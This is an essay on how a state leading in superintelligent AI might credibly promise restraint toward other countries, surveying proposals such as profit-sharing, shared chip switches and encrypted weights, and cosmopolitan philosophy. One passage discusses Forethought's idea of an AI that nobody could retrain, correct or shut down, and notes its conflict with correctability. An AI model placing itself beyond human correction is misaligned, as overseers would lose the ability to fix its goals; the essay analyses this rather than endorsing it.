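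Spending money to look peaceful doesn't solve the problem either, whether the leader pays at once, regardless of what it does later (a "sunk cost"), or keeps paying over time (an "installment cost"). If domination is worth 500, an aggressive leader will spend 50 to avoid a war before it is ready. It would even spend more than a peaceful leader, because it gains more from the delay.

A "reducible cost" works like a deposit that the leader recovers only by keeping its promise. If breaking the promise would gain the leader 500, a deposit of 600 would leave it 100 worse off for doing so. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals, but the deposit has to be worth more to the leader than domination.

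A "foreclosure guarantee" would make domination impossible, rather than just discouraging it. For example, the leading state could build only AI that can't design new weapons, or that refuses to do so no matter who asks. Rivals would have to check every powerful system they knew about and make sure no secret ones existed. Even harmless-looking AI might invent materials or machines that an army could use. And a system that refused to attack anyone might still help build one that would attack.

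### What the United States could do

Some measures need no new technology. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer intends its AI to behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter. But training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and whoever controls the model can change the document. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the government make such changes publicly, record any removal of safeguards and limit access to the altered models.

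They also suggest institutional checks, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, telling more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A consultation law worded like a bill proposed in 2014 might not cover an attack by AI. That bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas an AI attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

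All these measures are fairly weak, because a later government could reverse them. Patell and Guest hope that several of them together might reassure a rival, and that regular diplomacy would let the rival notice if American intentions began to change. One risk is that new rules for AI weapons would make rivals think such weapons were close to being developed.

The more speculative proposals would be harder to reverse. In an escrow arrangement, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise to leave other states free, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with domination, and a dominant army might be able to take them back. However, it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time, which is harder than attacking only one.

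"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the American arsenal and rivals were sure that no ordinary weapons were held in reserve. Each side would also have a reason to fool the sensors that detect an attack. It might be easier to build missiles that shut down over a particular country, because detecting a missile's location is easier than detecting who started a war.

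Automatic degradation would punish the leader without anyone having to decide to. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike could cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the states punishing it, and an AI agreement would have to punish the strongest state.

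Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Reassuring rivals and everyone else

They are more hopeful about restraint if rivals are uncertain about American power and intentions. The rival that attacks above a 10 percent risk of losing its independence might see a 50 percent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first. It could then tolerate a 40 percent chance of abuse, rather than 10 percent. Modest measures might keep its estimate of that chance below 40 percent. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to last until then.

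But some of this uncertainty would disappear as AI improved, so measures that satisfied China while superintelligence was a distant possibility might no longer be enough when the United States was about to build it.

Patell and Guest write about adversaries, and their argument appeals to American self-interest, because a preventive war would do great harm to the United States even if it won. That gives the United States little reason to restrain itself toward Malawi, which can't start such a war. Allies could threaten to withhold chips or machines instead, but they often fear something other than losing their independence, such as another order like that of June 2026 or pressure to drop a tax on American technology companies. A promise not to destroy their independence wouldn't rule out either.

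Weak states could still benefit from promises made to stronger ones, depending on how those promises worked. An AI that respected every country's sovereignty would protect Laos as well as China, but a limit that kept American missiles out of Chinese airspace would protect only China. Taiwan, which relies on American protection, might also worry about such a limit. A country without satellites or much of an intelligence service would need others to check that the United States was keeping its word.

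### An AI that refuses to crush other states

Forethought's plan for middle powers has a second stage in case they lose their economic and military leverage. Before that happens, they should demand that the United States build its superintelligence to always refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The superintelligence could still help the United States outgrow every other economy. People in other countries could then become very rich and remain free, even though their governments would have little power.

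In the optimistic case, the United States would give up little by binding itself to leave other countries free. It doesn't need to control Britain or Japan, and in return other countries would trade with it and leave its data centres alone.

Forethought also raises the main objection, which is that a binding promise would in effect require the United States to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, and Americans might consider that insane. The country would have to be unable to break the promise by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or sending the army to destroy the AI's data centres.

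Such an arrangement would also be very difficult to verify. Besides checking how the AI had been trained, inspectors would have to be confident that no group of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

Such a promise would also conflict with a common safety precaution. Researchers usually want to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, but an American government that could correct this AI could also remove its goal of respecting other countries' sovereignty. If nobody could correct the AI, every country would be stuck with its definition of sovereignty. A narrow definition might allow the United States to cut off a country's hospitals from AI, while a broad one might stop the United States from sanctioning an aggressor.

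Forethought expects that any real transfer of power would probably be gradual, with no clear point after which people could not take back control. Other states would then not know exactly when the promise had become binding. They would also lose leverage as they waited, so Forethought advises them to start with smaller demands, such as seeing the specifications of powerful AI used by the American government and requiring military AI to obey international law.

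### Sharing the profits

Other proposals would give outsiders a financial stake in the dominant AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The expected cost of signing early would be low, because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits.

The payments depend on a company's profit as a share of world output. The company would pay nothing on profit below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. Divided equally among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each. That money could matter a great deal to a family in Malawi, but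 it wouldn't give Malawi any power over the company.

The company's shareholders would pay, and outsiders would have no vote. O'Keefe and his co-authors left open who would distribute the money. One advantage over most taxes is that the money could go to people in any country. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging countries as one aim of sharing AI profits.

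The clause is a contract, and O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that companies might use loopholes or simply refuse to pay. The home government could also undermine it. They suggest the clause might excuse a company whose combined taxes and donations became too high. If it did, the home government could raise taxes until little or nothing was left for foreigners. It could also nationalise the company, and the clause would not prevent that.

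### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies developing AGI and so share in the profits. The host government would still regulate safety, but would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

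Votes could be much less evenly distributed than profits. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be restricted to founders or to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. If a company had 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the owners of those last 10 shares would receive 1 percent of the profit but have about 85 percent of the votes.

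Bostrom argues that even unequal share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude everyone outside the United States. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. The difference is small, and people outside the United States with no savings would own nothing in either case unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

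Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders at home would resist if the host government tried to seize the company. But the government could take the foreigners' shares and leave the rest alone. If foreigners owned 40 percent of the company and the government cancelled their shares, each remaining share would earn two-thirds more of the profit. American shareholders might still object for fear of being next, but they would also have a reason to stay quiet.

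Bostrom suggests further protections, such as treaties, data centres in several countries and shared control over whether the American ones keep running. For instance, twelve governments could each hold a digital key, and the American data centres would stop unless at least five governments regularly sent approval. Stopping them would then require at least eight governments to withhold approval.

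Bostrom admits that rivals would probably continue their own projects, since the United States could still refuse to sell them its best AI. He also says that his model is close to how the industry already works and that he isn't strongly convinced of it. He intends it mainly for the period before superintelligence, so it doesn't settle whether a leader would keep its promises afterwards.

### A project with several owners

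Governments could also develop AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964. Members invested in Intelsat, paid to use the satellites and received a return.

Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the first agreement. But important decisions needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American share, so the United States had to win some European support. On a few matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent,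 so with their support the United States could then overrule the Europeans.

The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. When that agreement took effect in 1973, it capped the US vote at 40 percent, and the American company that ran the satellite system began to lose that role. A leading state therefore did give up control as promised. But everyone had expected the US lead in satellites to shrink, whereas an AI leader's advantage might grow in an intelligence explosion. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to make such a deal.

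Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) followed with a more detailed proposal. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would provide 52 percent of the money and have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

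The other founders would own 15 percent, and other countries and companies could buy 23 percent, though companies couldn't vote. The remaining 10 percent would go to countries that followed the project's limits on training AI, with half divided equally between countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, Malawi would own about 0.04 percent. If the project made $5 trillion a year in profit, Malawi would receive nearly $2 billion, or about $90 per person.

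To stop the United States from taking over the project, half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and all the founders would have switches to disable the data centres. The project would also encrypt the AI's weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. This might prevent theft while the weights were encrypted. But a data centre needs decrypted weights to run a model, and the United States might be able to copy them then.

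Countries outside the project would receive a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have no switches or keys to enforce it. The earlier Forethought report left open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI may reach a point in an intelligence explosion where it alone decides whether to return power to others.

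### How the United States bound itself after 1945

The best historical argument that a dominant state can restrain itself comes from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory*. He studied what the winners of major wars did with their power. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them or build an order that they are willing to join. To build that order, it has to convince them that it won't dominate or abandon them.

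Ikenberry argues that the United States bound itself in this way after 1945 through international institutions and its own open political system. NATO, for example, committed the United States to defending Europe and tied European armies to American leadership. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, call American dominance "penetrated" because allies could influence decisions from inside. Allied diplomats could lobby Congress, follow public debates in Washington and see policy changes coming.

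These alliances did not weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed, though many scholars had expected them to. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry attributes this to the binding effect of institutions. The case is useful evidence because the United States had no serious military rival in the 1990s, but American power was still limited. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and the United States needed foreign trade and bases. A leading state with superintelligence might need neither trade nor bases.

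The United States also had a reason to bind itself in 1945 that an AI leader might lack. War had ruined most other large economies, and the American lead would shrink as they recovered. A state that expects its lead to shrink can gain by accepting limits now in return for rules that others will still follow later. A leader that expected its advantage to keep growing would have much less to gain from such a bargain.

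American restraint also applied mainly to other industrial democracies. The CIA helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, while the United States was building its alliances. Poor countries should therefore be cautious about expecting the same restraint.

US conduct since 2025 has made Ikenberry's account harder to accept, even for allies. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO member. He dropped the threat within days. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, treats the new tariffs and the strain on NATO as part of a general American retreat.

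Kagan (2026) argues in *America vs. the World* that the United States ended the old order because it no longer wanted to provide global security, not because it had become too weak. If he is right, the order's institutions restrained American governments only as long as those governments wanted restraint. This is the type shift problem, which arose here without superintelligence.

Foreign Affairs' *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) argues that it is too early to give up on American leadership after Trump, because his policies are reminding many Americans what they lose without it. A later president could repair some of the damage. Still, the change since 2025 suggests that institutions can make restraint attractive to a leading state for decades but cannot force that state to restrain itself once it no longer wants to. Other states would need something stronger than institutions if one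 election could put superintelligence in the hands of a government with no interest in keeping its predecessors' promises.

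## What do cosmopolitan principles ask of a dominant state?

If no institution can force a dominant state to restrain itself, people elsewhere depend partly on what its government and voters think they owe foreigners. Cosmopolitanism is the view that every human being has equal moral standing, whatever their nationality. Few philosophers today reject this general view, but philosophers disagree about what it requires. It might require only that a state not kill or starve foreigners, or it might require the state to give them the same claim as its own citizens to the wealth that AI produces.

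### The duty to rescue

By late 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees, and India was struggling to feed them in camps. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer responded with *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and all donors had given about £65 million in total. Britain had given less than £15 million, though it expected to spend £440 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

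Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do so. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. He held that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could help. In *Outsiders* (2004), Singer wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance. Distance can still matter in practice, because help sent a long way may not reach the right person.

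Distance is less of a practical problem with AI, since software reaches Lilongwe as quickly as Los Angeles. Suppose medical advice from the leader's AI cost $2 per person a year to provide, and four billion people in poorer countries lacked it. Supplying all of them would cost $8 billion a year, less than 0.03 percent of what the American economy produces. By Singer's principle, the leader could hardly justify refusing unless the same model was also dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

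But Singer's principle only requires people to prevent bad things, and he accepted that it would not apply if there were none left that they could prevent without unreasonable sacrifice. If AI gave everyone in Mali enough food, medicine and schooling, people in the leading state could be a thousand times richer than Malians and still owe them nothing more under it.

### A share of the gains

Cosmopolitans who object to the gap itself have usually turned to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. He thought they would choose what he called the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose one AI policy gives people in the leading state an income of 100 and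 people in the poorest country 5, a second gives them 60 and 12, and a third gives everyone 11. Applied to both countries together, the difference principle selects the second policy.

Rawls applied the difference principle only within a single state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* suggests that he started the modern debate on the subject by not speaking out against international inequality. Charles Beitz responded in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that if people choosing principles shouldn't know their class or talents, they shouldn't know their nationality either. They would then agree to share the benefits of natural resources, since nobody deserves to be born in a country that has more of them. Beitz also argued that the difference principle should apply to the whole world because trade and investment already join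 countries in one economic system.

Beitz's second argument applies well to AI. American models run on Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory, and they were trained on writing from all over the world. An American who has never published anything may gain a great deal from such a model while a Kenyan novelist whose books helped train it gains little, and their nationality is a poor reason for that difference.

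The training data can't support the whole argument for sharing, though. If people deserved a share in proportion to what they had written, English speakers would receive most of the money, since roughly half of all websites are in English. Speakers of Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, would receive almost nothing. A model also doesn't use up the text it learns from, and the text would be worth far less without the engineers and investors who built the model. The data do show that the leading state's citizens can't claim to have made the AI by themselves. The cosmopolitan argument for sharing is that nobody earns their nationality, which applies even to people whose languages no model has learned.

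Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher, relied on the duty not to harm others, which most people already accept. His *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) argues that rich countries uphold international rules that foreseeably keep people poor. For example, anyone who seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. Pogge proposed a levy on the use of natural resources that would have raised about 1 percent of world income for the poorest.

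If Pogge is right, it is worse for a leader to stop others from getting AI elsewhere than to decline to give its own away. Suppose the United States threatened to sanction any country that bought Chinese chips, and clinics in Malawi closed as a result. The United States would have caused the harm, and it would need a much better justification than for a refusal to help. But Pogge measured harm by whether people's human rights are secure, so in his argument, as in Singer's, the leader owes little to people who have enough.

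### What AI developers have promised

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". He called this cosmopolitan rule the "common good principle". He thought companies could follow it and still make ordinary profits, as long as gains above some enormous sum went to everyone.

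In its Charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI similarly promises to use any influence it has over artificial general intelligence "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own, as a trustee must with a child's inheritance.

A promise to benefit everyone can mean very little. If a company gave every foreigner one dollar and every shareholder a million, all of humanity would benefit. OpenAI set a higher standard in its filings for 2016 and 2017, where it aimed for benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune (2026). In its Charter, OpenAI promises broad benefits but doesn't mention evenness.

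In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive says he wants people to hold power in a decentralised way and "democratic processes" to settle key decisions about AI, but he doesn't specify which democracy should make them (Altman, 2026). An American election would exclude nearly everyone outside the United States, and a vote of all humanity would give Americans about 4 percent of the votes. OpenAI also has to obey American law whatever duty it feels to humanity, as it did when it released GPT-5.6 only to customers that the government had cleared.

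### Reasons to put citizens first

Rawls answered his cosmopolitan readers in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He accepted a duty to help societies too poor or badly organised to run decent institutions. But this duty of assistance ends once a society can govern itself decently. Richer societies then owe it no further transfers, however large the gap in wealth.

Rawls's main example has two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. He thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to support the second, because both had freely chosen how to live.

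The example is persuasive only if the poorer country could have chosen differently. In Sytsma's model of a self-reinforcing lead, a follower can fall further behind however sensible its policies are. Malawi also could never have chosen to become home to TSMC or OpenAI. Rawls could still reply that Malawians have no complaint once they have good institutions and enough to live on, but he couldn't justify this by saying that they chose their position.

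David Miller, a British philosopher, is also sceptical of global equality. In *Justice for Earthlings*, he argues that principles of justice grow out of particular social contexts, so principles that hold among fellow citizens don't automatically apply worldwide. His earlier book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) emphasises that each nation is responsible for its collective decisions. If a country invests heavily in education while its neighbour doesn't, equalising their incomes later would make both decisions pointless. Miller thinks that everyone has a claim to a minimum set of basic rights, and that nations may use what they produce beyond what those rights require for their own members.

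He adds that we have no agreed way to compare opportunities between cultures that value different things. This makes it hard to compare France with Japan, but much less hard to compare a state whose citizens live to 120 with one whose citizens die at 65. Miller himself worries about extreme inequality, because rich nations can use their wealth to dominate poor ones.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel drew a sharp line between citizens and foreigners in a 2005 article, later published in Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel, 2015). By the figures he cited, almost 20 percent of people lived on less than a dollar a day, while the richest 15 percent averaged $75 a day. He thought the rich clearly had a humanitarian duty to help people in extreme need. In his view, that duty depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, whereas justice concerns how their position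 compares with that of others.

Nagel thought such comparisons become a matter of justice only under a shared government. Like Thomas Hobbes, he argued that just institutions need a central authority to set and enforce the rules, because even well-meaning people can't maintain them unless they are sure others will comply. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. Foreigners are not in this relationship, and nobody has a duty to enter it with them, just as nobody has a duty to marry and have children.

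In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that Nagel leaves out duties that fall between emergency aid and full equality. For example, rule-makers might owe foreigners a hearing even if they didn't owe them an equal share. The hospitals that lost access to Fable 5 when the United States restricted it in June 2026 had no such hearing.

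### If one state could coerce everyone

On Nagel's view, a government owes equal concern to everyone it rules by force, so a dominant state that gained coercive power over the whole world might owe equal concern to everyone.

This could be very expensive. If Americans were 4 percent of the world's people and had 80 percent of its income, dividing income equally would cut their average income to a twentieth, assuming total income stayed the same. Nagel doesn't demand equal incomes, but even a much weaker standard would require huge transfers. A leader that accepted his argument would therefore have a strong reason not to rule other countries, or at least not to admit that it did.

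Nagel could resist the consequence. As Abizadeh (2007) explains in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, Nagel thinks justice applies only when a system of law coerces people and does so in their name. Border guards coerce foreigners, but nobody expects those foreigners to regard the immigration law as their own. Similarly, a dominant state might threaten to shut down other countries' power grids without claiming any authority over their people. Nagel could say that the state owed those people no equality.

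Abizadeh calls this perverse, because a tyrant could then escape the demands of justice by no longer pretending to rule on his subjects' behalf. His rule would be harder to criticise as unjust the closer it came to slavery.

Nagel can partly answer this. He believes that people have some rights against everyone, including rights against violence and enslavement, so he can condemn the tyrant for violating them. But on Nagel's view, the tyrant's victims would still have no claim to a fair share of what he took, which is hard to accept if their labour or resources made him rich.

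Nagel also counted colonial rule as a case where justice applies, because colonial governments expected their subjects to uphold the law and claimed to serve their interests. Colonial rulers needed to make such claims for practical reasons. Britain governed India with few British officials and depended on Indian clerks, police and soldiers to accept its orders. A leading state with superintelligent AI and robots might need no foreigners to carry out its orders, so it could rely on force without claiming to govern for anyone's benefit. Nagel's second condition would protect people least in that situation.

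Nagel argued that states usually began as unjust concentrations of power, and that their subjects then demanded a say in how rulers used it. He thought an unjust world power might likewise be a step towards a just one. In a student's blog post, *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, Ella (2023) makes the good objection that the American revolutionaries defeated Britain with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands, but people rebelling against a world power that served the rich countries would have no such allies. Rulers have also made concessions because they feared revolt, and a leader with good enough surveillance and loyal machines might have no reason to fear one.

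### Would a kind world ruler be acceptable?

Cosmopolitans care about persons, so a government that treats every person well may satisfy them even if it rules everyone. Mikalsen (2019), in *A Cosmopolitan Defense of State Sovereignty*, notes that many of them value a state's sovereignty mainly as a means of protecting human rights. If foreign rule protected those rights better, they would have little reason to defend the state's independence. The utilitarians among them could even welcome a world ruler who made people happier.

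That conclusion doesn't follow from cosmopolitanism alone. Mikalsen defends sovereignty on cosmopolitan grounds, and Pogge wanted to divide authority among local, national and global bodies so that none held too much.

Immanuel Kant, from whom many cosmopolitans take their ideas, opposed a single world ruler. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he recommended a federation of free states. He preferred even separate states, with the danger of war between them, to a universal monarchy formed by one power that had grown to dominate the rest. He argued that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

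Part of Kant's argument against a world monarchy rests on the difficulty of governing from far away, which was a serious problem when orders travelled by horse and ship. AI officials could apply the same law in every village at once. If that made a world monarchy stable, Kant would be wrong that it would collapse into anarchy, but there would be more reason to fear its despotism, since it might never end.

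Another of Kant's arguments doesn't depend on technology. He held that a state is a society of people whom nobody else may command, not a piece of property, so one state may not acquire another, even by purchase or gift. He thought a world republic would be right in principle, but he proposed a federation because states were unwilling to give up their independence. He might therefore have accepted a union that states joined freely, but he would not have accepted domination by the state with the best AI.

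In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices without being subject to your control. By this definition, a slave is unfree even if the owner never gives an unwelcome order. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do almost anything she likes. She can do it only because he allows it, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit has applied the same idea to relations between states.

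If he is right, the leader's good intentions aren't enough, and other countries need some control over what it can do to them. Members of Forethought's proposed AGI project would have some control through their shared keys and switches, but countries outside the project would have only a promise.

### A rich country with no power to refuse

Imagine a democracy of ten million people, five times as rich as it is now. The dominant state's AI runs the country's power grid and helps its doctors, judges and teachers. The dominant state could overturn any of the country's laws in an afternoon but hasn't done so in thirty years. Members of parliament know it could, so they quietly drop bills it might dislike.

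Singer's principle gives no grounds for complaint here, because nobody is suffering. Pogge's argument doesn't either, unless the right to self-government is among the human rights at risk. For Beitz, the difference principle permits the leader's greater wealth if it benefits the world's poorest people, though he could still object to the loss of self-government for other reasons.

The defenders of national priority are more troubled. Rawls wanted peoples to respect one another's freedom and independence, and this people is independent only as long as the leader allows it. Miller would object that its parliament can't really take responsibility for decisions it is afraid to make. The American philosopher Michael Walzer would probably agree with Miller, since a Carnegie Council (2009) article describes collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's view of states. Nagel would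 say that the leader owes these people equality only if it governs them in their own name, though he might still condemn its threats. Kant and Pettit would not think it enough that these people are wealthy.

Some of Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is, and that a mere power to interfere reduces it only slightly. If the leader never uses its power, they would say, the country is nearly as free as it looks. But if the chance of interference is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one interference in 50 years is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50). A country whose parliament already avoids certain subjects has also lost some freedom, even without interference.

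Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argues that complete non-domination is impossible, because a large enough group could always overpower anyone. That is true of countries today. A dozen of Switzerland's neighbours and trading partners could ruin it together, but they would first have to agree, and Switzerland could try to win some of them over. A dominant state could act alone, so other countries would be much less free than they are now, even if no country is ever perfectly safe.

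The harder objection to Pettit is that independence can lead to more deaths. Suppose the country could take back control of its hospitals, but its own systems were worse and 2,000 more people would die each year. A utilitarian would keep the foreign AI. Pettit could answer that citizens should make this choice themselves, and that they are free if they can change their minds later. Pettit's answer seems better, but a dominant state could stop citizens from reversing their choice at any time.

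### Who speaks for humanity?

Realists in international relations doubt that any of these principles would restrain a powerful state. E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, wrote in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that dominant groups tend to mistake their own interests for everyone's. Britain recommended free trade to the whole world in the nineteenth century, when its factories were the most advanced and had the most to gain from open markets. Many of its advocates were sincere, which Carr thought made the doctrine more effective.

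The German jurist Carl Schmitt made a harsher accusation in *The Concept of the Political*, published before he joined the Nazi Party in 1933. He thought a state that fights in the name of humanity is taking a universal idea for itself to use against its enemy, whom it can then treat as an outlaw from humanity and fight without limits. Schmitt's own career is a reason to doubt that giving up the idea of a common humanity would restrain states, since the government he served openly rejected that idea and murdered millions of people.

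The accusation could apply to AI if a leading state forbade everyone else to build powerful AI, said it was protecting humanity from a catastrophe, and kept both the AI and the profits. OpenAI says it doesn't want power concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals, but it is one of a few companies at the frontier. The leading state's warning could still be true, because AI that helps people make biological weapons would be dangerous in anyone's hands. A useful test is whether that state would accept the same rule if another state were ahead. Few Americans would trust a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence just because Beijing had promised to use it for the good of humanity.

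But public principles also give weaker states something to use against stronger ones. Once a government has claimed to act for everyone, critics at home and abroad can ask why hospitals in Nairobi pay more than hospitals in Boston. They couldn't accuse it of hypocrisy if it had claimed only to pursue its own interests. Carr himself thought that pure realism gave people no goal to work towards, and that those who gained most from an international order could keep it only by making it tolerable to those who gained least. A dominant state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have less reason to make such concessions.

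A principle is also more useful to the weak if it is specific enough for them to check whether it is being followed. A state can claim to benefit humanity whatever it does. But if it promises to offer hospitals in every country the same medical AI, on the same day and at the same price, a health minister in Malawi can tell whether it has kept the promise.

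## Has the language of shared humanity ever restrained national interest?

Powerful states have often said they were acting for humanity. To judge whether this language changed what they did, we need to know what a state gave up, how much that hurt its interests, and whether it had other reasons to do the same thing.

### Britain and the slave trade

In 1807 Britain banned its own people from trading in slaves, then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes this as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The paper counts a government's action as costly and moral only if the government justified it on moral grounds and it left the country's citizens worse off overall.

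Britain had a lot to lose from its campaign against the slave trade. Its ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar with slave labour. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly of disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their income between 1975 and 1996 in aid that didn't have to be spent on the donor's own goods.

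Most of the cost of abolition to Britain was lost business. Giving up the slave trade itself cost 0.55 percent of national income a year, and lower exports to the British West Indies cost another 0.54 percent. The navy, courts and diplomacy took only 0.05 percent. The total is much less certain than the naval budget, because nobody can observe the trade Britain would have had without abolition. But Britons knew they were paying. Parliament gave slave owners £20 million in compensation in 1833, and for eleven years British families paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar grown without slaves.

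Britain's campaigners against the slave trade had less cosmopolitan motives than the language of shared humanity suggests. By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was wrong because everyone had a right to liberty, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. Most of the eventual campaigners were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the established Church. They saw slavery, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as parts of the same corruption. They feared that God would punish England for it, so they saw ending the slave trade as part of saving their own country.

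Dissenters never had a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 percent of voters, while the two main parties were between 4 and 16 points apart at elections. In 1841 the Whig government tried to end the duties that protected British colonial sugar from cheaper sugar grown by slaves elsewhere. Thirty-three of its MPs deserted it, and it fell. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a moral cause they don't much care about because they need its supporters.

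The Dissenters lost the same argument five years later, when voters who wanted cheap sugar were also well organised. Parliament equalised the sugar duties, and demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s, slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak of the trade.

Kaufmann and Pape may separate religion too sharply from concern for humanity. Someone who believes God will punish England for enslaving Africans must also believe Africans matter. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade because it was inhumane, even though they expected to lose sales in Africa. Belief in a common humanity seems to have been necessary for the campaign, but Britain would not have paid for it without religion and close elections.

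The campaign also depended on British power. At its peak, it used over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols freed about 150,000 people in all, but slavers carried about 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. In June 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil agreed to stop the trade that September. Britain was more careful with strong countries. It let its agreement to search French ships lapse in 1845, after protests in France, and twice backed down when the United States objected to its patrols.

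Moral language against the slave trade restrained British profits but not British power over weaker states. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that the fight against the slave trade gave rise to the idea that states could enforce humanitarian rules by military means. Britain annexed Lagos in 1861, giving the suppression of the slave trade as a reason. Kaufmann and Pape expect that future moral campaigns may also come from one powerful state acting alone, and that other societies may not welcome them.

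### The norm against nuclear weapons

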